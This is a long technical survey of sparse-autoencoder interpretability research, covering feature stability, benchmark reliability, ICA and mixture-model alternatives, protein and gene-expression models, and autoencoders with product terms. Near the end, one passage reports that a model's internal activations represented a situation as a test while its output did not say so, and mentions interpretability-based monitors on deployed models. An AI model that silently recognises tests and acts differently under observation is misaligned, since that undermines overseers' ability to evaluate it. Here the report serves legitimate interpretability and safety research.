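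The unstable features were not simply noise, because they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The subspace they spanned in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An unstable latent can therefore be an arbitrary axis in a real subspace, which resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis. It is unknown whether this explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

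Stability does not establish that a feature is true either. In the earlier hedging example, every seed that trained successfully would find the same mixed direction, (0.85, 0.53). L1 autoencoders were the most stable design in the GPT-2 experiments, with 0.3% of features unstable at 62 active latents, even though the L1 penalty favours absorption. They also explained less variance than TopK, 0.83 against 0.89 at similar sparsity.

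Measuring feature stability reveals the failure that Heap and colleagues described. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, interpretability scores could still be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. Their classifier used six simple statistics, including how often a latent is active and how much it contributes to reconstruction. On Pythia-70M with 64 active latents, it ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

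Crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was the best single predictor, at 82%. Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. To test whether a feature in a crowded region might have a match merely because many directions lie nearby, they rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence with the first. No feature then had a match above 0.7, and crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. Genuine matches were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

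The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it reached 77% after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that network, but did worse than chance without rescaling. It could screen a dictionary with little compute, although its predictions have the same limits as evidence that stability has.

### Different dictionary sizes and training texts

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes a more demanding test. It assumes that a model builds every representation from a few "atoms" in a fixed list, and that the representation determines which atoms are present. If the inputs are varied enough, no exact dictionary can use fewer features per input than the dictionary of atoms does. Any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

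Real dictionaries are approximate and probably too small, so the more useful result is what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. A well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. This gives three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two embedding models:

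| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of a small dictionary persist in all larger ones | About 70% of directions from dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger ones, up to 131,072 latents |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for PCA |
| Large dictionaries contain both parent and child features | Recovery was best at the two largest sizes, for every level of three hierarchies |

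The third prediction conflicts with the common view that general features keep splitting into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. For words that begin with "a", the general feature became harder to find at intermediate sizes and then returned at larger ones. This did not happen when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active latents as the largest, so the splitting may result from too strict a limit on how many latents can be active.

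A persistence rate of 70% is good evidence that many features are not by-products of the dictionary's size and training text. It is stronger evidence than stability across seeds, because mixtures caused by a shortage of latents should change when latents are added.

The test's matching threshold was loose, at a similarity of only 0.7. The hedged direction (0.85, 0.53) has a similarity of 0.85 with the pure feature f1, so the test would count this mixture in a small dictionary as the same feature as f1 in a larger one. The theorem also guarantees much less than the experiment found. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of m, so quadrupling the dictionary size doubles that number. The 70% figure agrees with the theory's direction, but the theory did not predict its size. Both models in the test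 produce text embeddings, so the result may not hold for the internal activations of language models that generate text.

### Relevance to a chosen label

In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, many will correlate with sentiment by chance. Geneticists face the same problem when they test thousands of genes, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) borrows a statistical method for it, Model-X knockoffs. The null hypothesis for each latent is that it adds no information about the sentiment label once the other latents are known.

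Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The analysis covered only the 512 latents with the highest average activity, because there were too many latents to estimate all their correlations.

The next step creates a synthetic stand-in, called a knockoff, for each latent. Knockoffs correlate with one another and with the other latents as the originals do. Swapping a latent with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged. The program generates the knockoffs without the sentiment labels, so they cannot add any information about sentiment.

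A classifier then predicts sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with an L1 penalty on its weights. Each latent receives the score

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its stand-in|.

If a latent is irrelevant, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its stand-in, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant latents have W ≥ t. The method selects every latent with W at or above the smallest threshold t for which

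(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are irrelevant, at 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents (25%) passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on the stand-ins having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but a sparse autoencoder's latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. A classifier could respond differently to a latent and its stand-in for that reason alone, so the true error rate may not be 10%.

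Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not support that description. A latent that detects French text could be real but irrelevant to sentiment. Relevant latents can also fail the test. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything once the other is known, so the null hypothesis is true for both. This is a particular problem for dictionaries that have split one feature among several latents.

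### How reliable are the scores?

All these comparisons depend on noisy scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six metrics from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different seeds, tracked scores during training, and checked whether the scores agreed with the true quality of autoencoders trained on planted features.

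The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) metric trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures whether the others are undamaged. The spurious correlation removal (SCR) metric starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained only on male doctors, and measures how much removing the gender latents reduces the bias.

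In the table, the smallest reliable difference is how far apart two single scores must be before the gap exceeds the noise in scoring, at 95% confidence. The last column gives the rank correlation with MCC on planted features:

| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
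| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Cannot be tested |
| Causal editing, overall score | 0.004 | Cannot be tested |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, removing 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, removing 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Interpretability and causal editing scores need natural language, so planted features cannot validate them. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines did well on both, among other scores.

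TPP had almost no correlation with MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. The correlation was higher at 500 latents, but it was higher still, at 0.71, for planted features that the dictionary was too small to include, where there should have been no correlation. At its usual setting, SCR gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, both metrics got worse as training continued. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

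Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable of the six. The standard version uses only five datasets. With one run of each autoencoder, it cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than 0.035, and the gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen-decoder version on Gemma was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which helps. Probing accuracy also reaches its ceiling early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

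Small design changes are even harder to evaluate. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores, counting different settings of the same metric separately. Only seven scores differed between variants by more than the seed noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error separated the variants most clearly, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right.

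### Real signals that are hard to interpret

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, which looks like a failure of sparsity. They are also hard to describe from the texts that activate them, so they may be artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation on Gemma-2-2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They defined dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

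The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, which suggests that the training procedure does not produce them regardless of the data. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so dense latents come from particular directions in the network's activations. Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

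Some dense latents have simple meanings that an ordinary description would miss. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. In another group, each latent raises or lowers the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. For the "R" latent, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R. This pattern is obvious from the network's output, but not necessarily from the texts that activate the latent.

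A third group of latents could not be interpreted from either their inputs or their outputs. These latents lie mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which word the network predicts, and the few tokens they promote are usually meaningless fragments. Yet removing some of these directions changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of the network's uncertainty about the next word. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held fixed a scaling step that the network applies to its activations, which suggests that the network uses these directions to adjust its confidence through that step. Removing other latents in the group had a negligible effect, so their role, if any, is unknown.

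The removal experiment shows that the subspace is real, but it doesn't show that each dense latent is the right axis within it. The axes may depend on the seed here too.

A fourth group may not have a fixed meaning. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the network's activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which topic the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge rated about 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. A standard interpretability test collects examples from many texts, so it would probably give these latents a low score even though they have a specific effect in each text.

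## How do the methods compare on trained language and biological models?

In 2023 Cunningham, Huben and colleagues reported that features from sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than directions from PCA or ICA. Results like this helped make autoencoders the standard tool for studying language models. According to Liu and Han, however, the ICA in that comparison came from an off-the-shelf version of FastICA, which often fails to converge on language-model activations. Part of the reported gap between autoencoders and ICA may therefore be due to the software.

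### ICA with better convergence

Liu and Han changed the fitting procedure in three ways. They divide each activation by its length, which reduces the influence of a few tokens with very large activations. They accept a fit once 95% of the components have settled, and flag the rest as unstable. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again. With one million activations from GPT-2 Small, FastICA originally converged on 2 of 12 layers. Dividing by length raised this to 8, and the looser acceptance rule raised it to 10. However, dividing by length means the components no longer contain any information about an activation's length.

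Liu and Han then drew 50 converged components at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. For each component, annotators read the texts that gave the strongest scores, proposed a label, and wrote prompts to test it. In a sentence about playing outside after homework, replacing "after" with "when" changed one component's score at that word from −22.4 to −1.0. The annotators found labels for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of them. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other six.

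These rates are high, but they depend on the judgement of a few experts. The audit also covered only ICA components, so autoencoder latents might have done equally well under the same careful procedure.

ICA may also favour features that are easy to label. Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text a component needed to respond. More non-Gaussian components tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that responds to a single rare word is very non-Gaussian and easy to describe. About a third of the sampled components responded mainly to particular words.

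In sparse probing, ICA was about as accurate as public autoencoders on all three models, and consistently better than PCA. This is a good result for ICA because it had far fewer features to choose from. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so ICA can return at most 2,304 components. The test counted the positive and negative sides of each component separately, which gives at most 4,608 features, compared with about 16,000 latents in the public autoencoder.

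Liu and Han also used targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing features lowers the accuracy of only the intended classifier. ICA did better than the autoencoders when few features were removed, but the autoencoders matched or beat it when many were. This evidence is weaker because Chanin's audit found that the metric is a poor measure of feature quality at its usual setting, a problem Liu and Han acknowledge.

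ICA and sparse autoencoders find partly different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar direction in a public autoencoder's dictionary. Among the components they had labelled for Gemma, the best similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of 0.43. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a best similarity of about 0.09 with 16,000 other random directions. Most components are therefore far more similar to the dictionary than a random direction would be, but few have a close match.

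ICA takes little computation, which makes it useful for a first look at a network. Liu and Han note that Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, required more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

ICA and sparse autoencoders both use directions that apply everywhere in the activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divided the space into regions and fitted a separate factor analysis to each. In their model, a mixture of factor analysers, an activation first comes from region k with probability πk. Its value is then

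x = μk + Wk z + noise,

where μk is the centre of the region and the other terms are those of factor analysis, with Gaussian factors and noise. The columns of Wk are the region's main directions of variation. All regions share the same diagonal matrix of noise variances, Ψ, so the probability density of an activation is

p(x) = Σ πk N(x; μk, Ck), with Ck = Wk Wkᵀ + Ψ,

where N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance. Training maximises the average of log p(x). The model therefore has an explicit likelihood, which a standard sparse autoencoder lacks.

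Bayes' rule gives the probability that an activation came from region k:

P(k | x) = πk N(x; μk, Ck) / Σj πj N(x; μj, Cj).

This probability depends on a region's shape as well as the distance to its centre. Suppose two equally likely regions in a plane have centres at (0, 0) and (6, 0). The first has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second has the reverse. The point (4, 0) is closer to the second centre, but it belongs to the first region with probability 0.77 because that region stretches towards it. If the noise variance is 1 in both directions, the point's estimated local offset from the first centre is (3.6, 0), and the remaining 0.4 is attributed to noise.

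Shafran and colleagues trained such models on 100 million activations from each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. The models had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten factors per region. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, while others were as narrow as the word "National". In the "National" region, one direction promoted words about sports leagues and another words about government committees.

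As in ordinary factor analysis, the data determine only the subspace that a region's directions span, not the individual directions. Shafran and colleagues recognise this and consider the whole subspace when they judge whether a local offset is interpretable. But they also label individual directions as semantic or syntactic, and those labels could change under a rotation that fits the data equally well.

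The model also assumes that each activation comes from a single region, and that activations within a region follow a Gaussian distribution. Assigning each activation to one region is inefficient if a network combines features freely. Thirteen independent features that are either on or off have 8,192 combinations, about as many as the middle-sized model has regions. The local factors can account for some of that variation, but a Gaussian poorly describes a feature that is usually absent.

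A concept can also be split across several regions, much as sparse autoencoders split a feature across several latents. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

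### Localisation and steering

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark called MIB to test whether these parts matter to the network. Each task concerns a variable that the network should represent, such as the continent an entity belongs to or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A supervised search selects the parts of a representation that seem to contain the variable. The researchers then change those parts and check whether the network's answers change as they should. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column shows DAS, a supervised method that learns its own directions for each variable.

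| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
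| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture model did better than the autoencoder on all eight tasks. Shafran and colleagues trained the mixture model on the benchmark's training data, which may have helped. They took the other methods' scores from the published benchmark. PCA did better than the autoencoder on four of the eight tasks, so sparse features gave no clear advantage over PCA.

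Using only the centres of the regions hardly changed Gemma's scores for continent, language and country, but accuracy on the multiple-choice task fell from 80% to 39%. The position of the right answer is therefore encoded mostly in the variation within regions, which a simple clustering method would discard.

Shafran and colleagues steered with the mixture model by moving activations part of the way towards a region's centre, and with autoencoders by adding a latent's direction to the activation. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The mixture model's median score was roughly double the autoencoders' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although one of the two Llama layers did less well. Prompting and a supervised method did better than both. The test used only the centres, so it provides no evidence about the local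 factors. Moving towards an average of real activations may also be less disruptive than adding a direction, whatever the quality of the features.

Shafran and colleagues also report that about 75% of an autoencoder's active features were not interpretable from the context. In their main comparison, they calculated the interpretable share of a reconstruction, weighting each part by its length. The share was 0.29 for the autoencoders and 0.96 for the mixture model, based on 50 activations per method.

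The gap is large, but the two methods had to meet different criteria. An autoencoder latent counted as interpretable if its public description was related to the text. For the mixture model, annotators also judged whether the local offset placed the activation in a coherent cluster. Public descriptions can be wrong. Liu and Han examined a Gemma latent described as "positive affirmations and encouragement". Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interests and 77 on the same sentence about a man, so it seems to respond partly to gender. Some of the 75% may be meaningful latents with bad descriptions.

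### Concepts spread over many latents

A single concept can also be spread over several latents, each hard to interpret by itself. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar. Every sentence had a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and the researchers could control how strongly two of these were correlated. For example, they could make positive sentences more likely to be about science. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

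Most latents responded to only one concept, but it usually took many latents to represent a concept. Classifiers kept improving noticeably until they used at least ten latents. Supervised probes identified the concepts much better than the autoencoders did. Most methods, including the probes, performed worse once the correlation between two concepts exceeded about 0.5.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with the most influential latent for each concept and divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on unrelated ones. With almost uncorrelated training data, this ratio averaged 0.25 to 0.33, depending on the model and type of autoencoder. At a ratio of 0.25, the total effect on unrelated concepts is four times the intended effect. Seven to nine of the grammar's 11 concept values (such as "past" for tense) count as unrelated in each case, so the average effect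 on each is roughly half the intended one.

Stronger correlations in the training data did not noticeably worsen the side effects of steering, so they are probably not the main cause. Steering at five times a latent's highest normal activation may have exaggerated the side effects. However, the effects of two latents added up almost exactly, so one can predict their combined effect from their separate effects, even though each also affects concepts other than the intended one.

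### Protein language models

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on a small version of ESM2 and compared their latents with expert annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched an annotation with an F1 above 0.5, while no layer of ESM2 had more than 46 neurons that did. But the autoencoder has 32 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, so the shares that matched are much closer, at about 25% and 14%. The latents also covered up to 143 different annotations, while the neurons covered 15.

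As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM2's weights. Latents from the shuffled network matched no annotations of this kind, though hundreds still matched individual amino acids. The annotated features therefore depend on what ESM2 learned.

Their F1 score is lenient because it measures precision for individual amino acids but counts an annotated region as found if the latent is active anywhere in it. For example, one latent responds to two positions in a protein region hundreds of amino acids long, and its recall is 0.011 by the usual definition and 1.0 by theirs. This scoring is fair to a latent that detects a specific part of a region, but a match does not mean the latent represents the whole region.

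Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, compared these autoencoders with a diffusion model. They mixed ESM2's activations with random noise and trained a network to undo the mixing. The network thereby learns the distribution of activations without assuming sparsity or linear features. They then looked for single units inside it that detect Swiss-Prot annotations. The table gives averages over 110 annotations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

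| Source of the best single unit | Small ESM2 (8 million parameters) | Larger ESM2 (650 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| ESM2's own neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Single activation coordinates | 0.833 | 0.872 |

The diffusion model's units were the best detectors, but they contained little information that the autoencoder lacked. In the small model, twenty autoencoder latents together matched the diffusion model's unit on 94 of the 104 annotations where that unit had performed best. In the larger model, they matched it on 101 of 105. As in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, the autoencoder had spread the information over several latents. For ten continuous properties, such as a protein's electric charge, the two methods were about equally good on the larger model.

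More surprisingly, the autoencoder's best latent was no better than the best single coordinate of the larger model's activations. In the small model, it was worse than the best neuron. This is compatible with the large count that Simon and Zou report, because a dictionary can have many latents that match annotations without having the best detector for each one.

A latent that detects a structure well may also be useless for producing it. Hinjos and Urcelay fixed individual autoencoder latents at high values while ESM2 generated new proteins. This produced more helices, but not more strands or zinc fingers. The zinc-finger latent had an F1 of 0.907 as a detector, but fixing it never produced a recognisable zinc finger. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest that a helix depends on nearby amino acids, while the other structures require distant parts of the sequence to fit together.

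More practical tests have given mixed results. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) predicted how well mutated proteins work from as few as eight measured examples. Autoencoder latents gave better predictions than ESM2 itself in 58% of tests. In protein design, steering with latents produced the best variant for five of six datasets, although most of the scores were computer predictions.

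### Do protein features match contacts?

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* showed that reconstructions preserve information about contacts, but did not show whether individual latents represent them. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* provides some evidence on this by testing whether the shape of the protein around an amino acid, including the amino acid's number of contacts, predicts when a latent is active. In the middle layer studied, 93% of latents had a statistically significant association with shape, but most associations were weak. On a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect prediction is 1, only 18% of those latents scored above 0.3, and 6% above 0.6.

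The paper also reports that removing 200 latents, one at a time, shifted ESM2's predicted contacts more than removing comparable latents did. This is evidence that ESM2 uses some of these features to predict contacts. But a contact is a relation between two specific sites, and a latent that is active on amino acids with many contacts doesn't identify which sites they contact.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, studied ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from ESM2's activations. The folding part of ESMFold keeps a vector for each amino acid and one for every pair of amino acids. The team trained autoencoders on both kinds of vector, then tested whether adding the resulting latents to ESM2's activations helped a classifier find contacts.

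Adding the latents to ESM2's activations raised the classifier's score for contacts by 0.318 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the score with ESM2's activations alone must have been below 0.69. Adding latents shuffled between examples changed the score by only about 0.01. The gain shows that the latents contain information about contacts, but not that any single latent corresponds to a particular contact, because a classifier can combine many latents. The gain is expected, since ESMFold's training rewards accurate structures. Properties of single amino acids, by contrast, could already be predicted from ESM2's activations.

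Migliorini and colleagues used latents from Boltz-2, another structure-prediction network with pair vectors, to predict their test annotations. Depending on the layer, they predicted 24–29% of the annotations with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8% using neurons from ESM2. The network and the method both differ in this comparison, so it cannot show how much the autoencoder contributed. The latents also explained about half the variance in Boltz-2's predictions of binding between molecules and proteins. This helps in understanding Boltz-2 but does not test whether the latents match the physical interactions.

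### Hidden variables in gene expression

Gene-expression data can be simulated with known hidden variables, which allows a more direct test. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) simulated a set of basic programs, modified them with other influences such as cell type, and generated gene counts from the modified programs. Schuster then trained an ordinary autoencoder on the counts and sparse autoencoders on its latent representation.

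Individual sparse autoencoder latents matched the gene counts and the last stage of hidden variables almost perfectly. They did not match the basic programs at the start of the process, which a biologist would most want to find. This failure is understandable, because those programs affect the data only through the later variables. The sparse autoencoders had no significant advantage over PCA, ICA and a related matrix method, which recovered the variables about equally well.

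Schuster also applied the method to a real model of human bone marrow cells. One latent seemed to be a plausible biological feature: it followed the development of red blood cells, and increasing it changed the predicted activity of genes related to gas transport.

However, the code as a whole was not sparse in the usual sense. The model describes each cell with 20 numbers, but an average cell activated about 186 latents. In 20 dimensions, any sum of 186 directions with positive weights can also be written as a positively weighted sum of at most 20 of those directions, so a cell's active latents are far from the sparsest possible description of it.

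### How laboratories use these methods

Leading AI laboratories have become less focused on decomposing whole networks into features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) reports, for example, that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety.

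One newer method replaces the list of features with text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The team checked such findings with independent methods, which is necessary because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions.

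Work on sparse autoencoders continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool in June and presented a new variant from the company's fellowship programme. The public Qwen autoencoders used in Liu and Han's comparison also came out in 2026.

Others doubt that a separate dictionary is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in very large models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a model with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for why the early neurons were hard to interpret. The protein results give this view mixed support, since neurons were better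 detectors than autoencoder latents in the small ESM2 model but worse in the larger one.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of neural networks through interpretable components, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. It has had more success translating activations into text, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

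## Can sparse autoencoders be made to represent interactions?

A standard sparse autoencoder has no term for interactions, because its decoder adds up directions and its penalty treats the latents as independent. Some researchers have tried building products into the autoencoder. Others train an ordinary autoencoder and then fit a probability model to its latents. The results are hard to compare because the studies use "interaction" in at least three senses.

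### Three meanings of "interaction"

In the loosest sense, two latents interact if they are active together more often than they would be by chance. This is only a correlation, and a shared topic is enough to produce it.

In another sense, two latents interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For any quantity g that depends on which of the two latents are on, the difference is

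Δ = g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither).

Here g could be the reconstructed activation or the probability a language model assigns to a word. If Δ is zero, the effects are additive.

In the third sense, an interaction is a coupling in the law that generates the data, as in the spin chain. The same calculation applies, with g equal to the logarithm of the probability. The coupling J between two spins is Δ/4, where Δ is computed with all other variables held fixed.

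These senses can come apart. Suppose that two features are each on half the time, independently, and that the activation is

x = z1 d1 + z2 d2 + z1 z2 d3,

where z1 and z2 are 0 or 1 and the three directions are perpendicular with length 1. The features are on together exactly as often as chance predicts, and the law for z1 and z2 has no coupling. Yet Δ for the activation is d3, because the combination adds a direction that neither feature produces alone.

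### Why an additive decoder needs another latent

No additive decoder with one latent for each of these two features can reproduce the data. Its constant and directions cancel in the formula for Δ, whatever their values, so its Δ is always zero. The best such decoder uses the directions d1 + ½d3 and d2 + ½d3, and misses every data point by a quarter of d3. It still explains 91% of the variance, so the failure would be easy to overlook.

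The reconstruction becomes perfect with a third latent, which has direction d3 and is on only when both features are. But the dictionary would not record that this latent stands for a combination of the other two. An L1 penalty would also favour absorption, with a single latent for the sum d1 + d2 + d3. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An additive decoder with latents for "star" and "coffee" cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both, so the autoencoder needs a separate latent for the company.

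If features are only ever on or off, we cannot tell from the data whether d3 belongs to a product of two features or to a third feature that happens to accompany them. Variation in the features' strengths can help us distinguish these cases. If the two features have strengths 2 and 3, a true product contributes 6 d3, and doubling either strength doubles the contribution. A separate third feature need not follow this rule.

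### A decoder with products

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and changes only the decoder, which becomes

x̂ = b + C₁a + λ₂ C₂a² + λ₃ C₃a³, with a = Uᵀz.

Each entry of a is a weighted sum of the latents. The decoder squares and cubes each sum, and the matrices C turn the results into directions in activation space. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives a standard autoencoder.

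The products come from squaring, as in the quadratic hidden units of a restricted Boltzmann machine. If one entry of a is u1 z1 + u2 z2, its square contains the term 2 u1 u2 z1 z2. One squared sum can represent the two-feature example exactly. The square enters the log-probability in the Boltzmann machine but the reconstructed activation in PolySAE, so PolySAE models non-additive effects and does not define a probability distribution over the latents.

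A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own direction. PolySAE therefore makes all pairs share a few squared sums (64 for GPT-2 Small). The columns of U must be perpendicular, which keeps these sums from duplicating one another. For GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has about 3% more parameters than a standard autoencoder, and training took 108 minutes instead of 90.

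Koromilas and colleagues compared it with standard autoencoders that had the same number of latents and the same 64 active latents. They scored how well a single latent identifies a class, such as a text's language or topic, on six datasets. The table averages their results over the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs:

| Network | F1 (%), standard | F1 (%), PolySAE | Squared error, standard | Squared error, PolySAE |
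|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66 | 78 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 67 | 76 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68 | 77 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64 | 68 | 1.62 | 1.66 |

The average gain in F1 is about 8 points. With five latents per class instead of one, it shrinks to between 5 and 6.

### Do PolySAE's gains come from interactions?

PolySAE can reproduce a standard autoencoder, so its lowest possible training error is no higher than the standard autoencoder's. Surprisingly, its measured error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three. If products of latents made up much of the activations, a decoder that includes these products should have reconstructed them better.

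The gain in F1 is real, but only indirect evidence that the autoencoder represents interactions. The classifiers read latents from the ordinary encoder and never use the product terms. Those terms may have helped the encoder learn better latents, but the new way of building the decoder may also have helped. In an ablation on GPT-2 Small, making the columns of U perpendicular raised F1 by 2.9 points by itself. The missing control is the same decoder with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero. A version with only the squares and cubes of single latents would also be useful, because terms such as z1² add flexibility without representing any interaction.

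Koromilas and colleagues also asked whether the decoder had only learned which latents occur together. They measured the strength of each pair's product term from the decoder weights and found almost no correlation with how often the pair was on together (0.06). For a standard autoencoder, the covariance of two latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same count, which is unsurprising because covariance itself measures how latents vary together. The near-zero correlation rules out the explanation that the decoder only learned co-occurrence, but random weights would also produce it. And if two latents are never on together, their product is always zero, so the data don't directly constrain the strength of their product term.

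To test whether the products are meaningful, the researchers had a language model rate 70,000 pairs with non-negligible strength. About 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. It is hard to know whether 12% is high without ratings for pairs that are often active together but have weak product terms.

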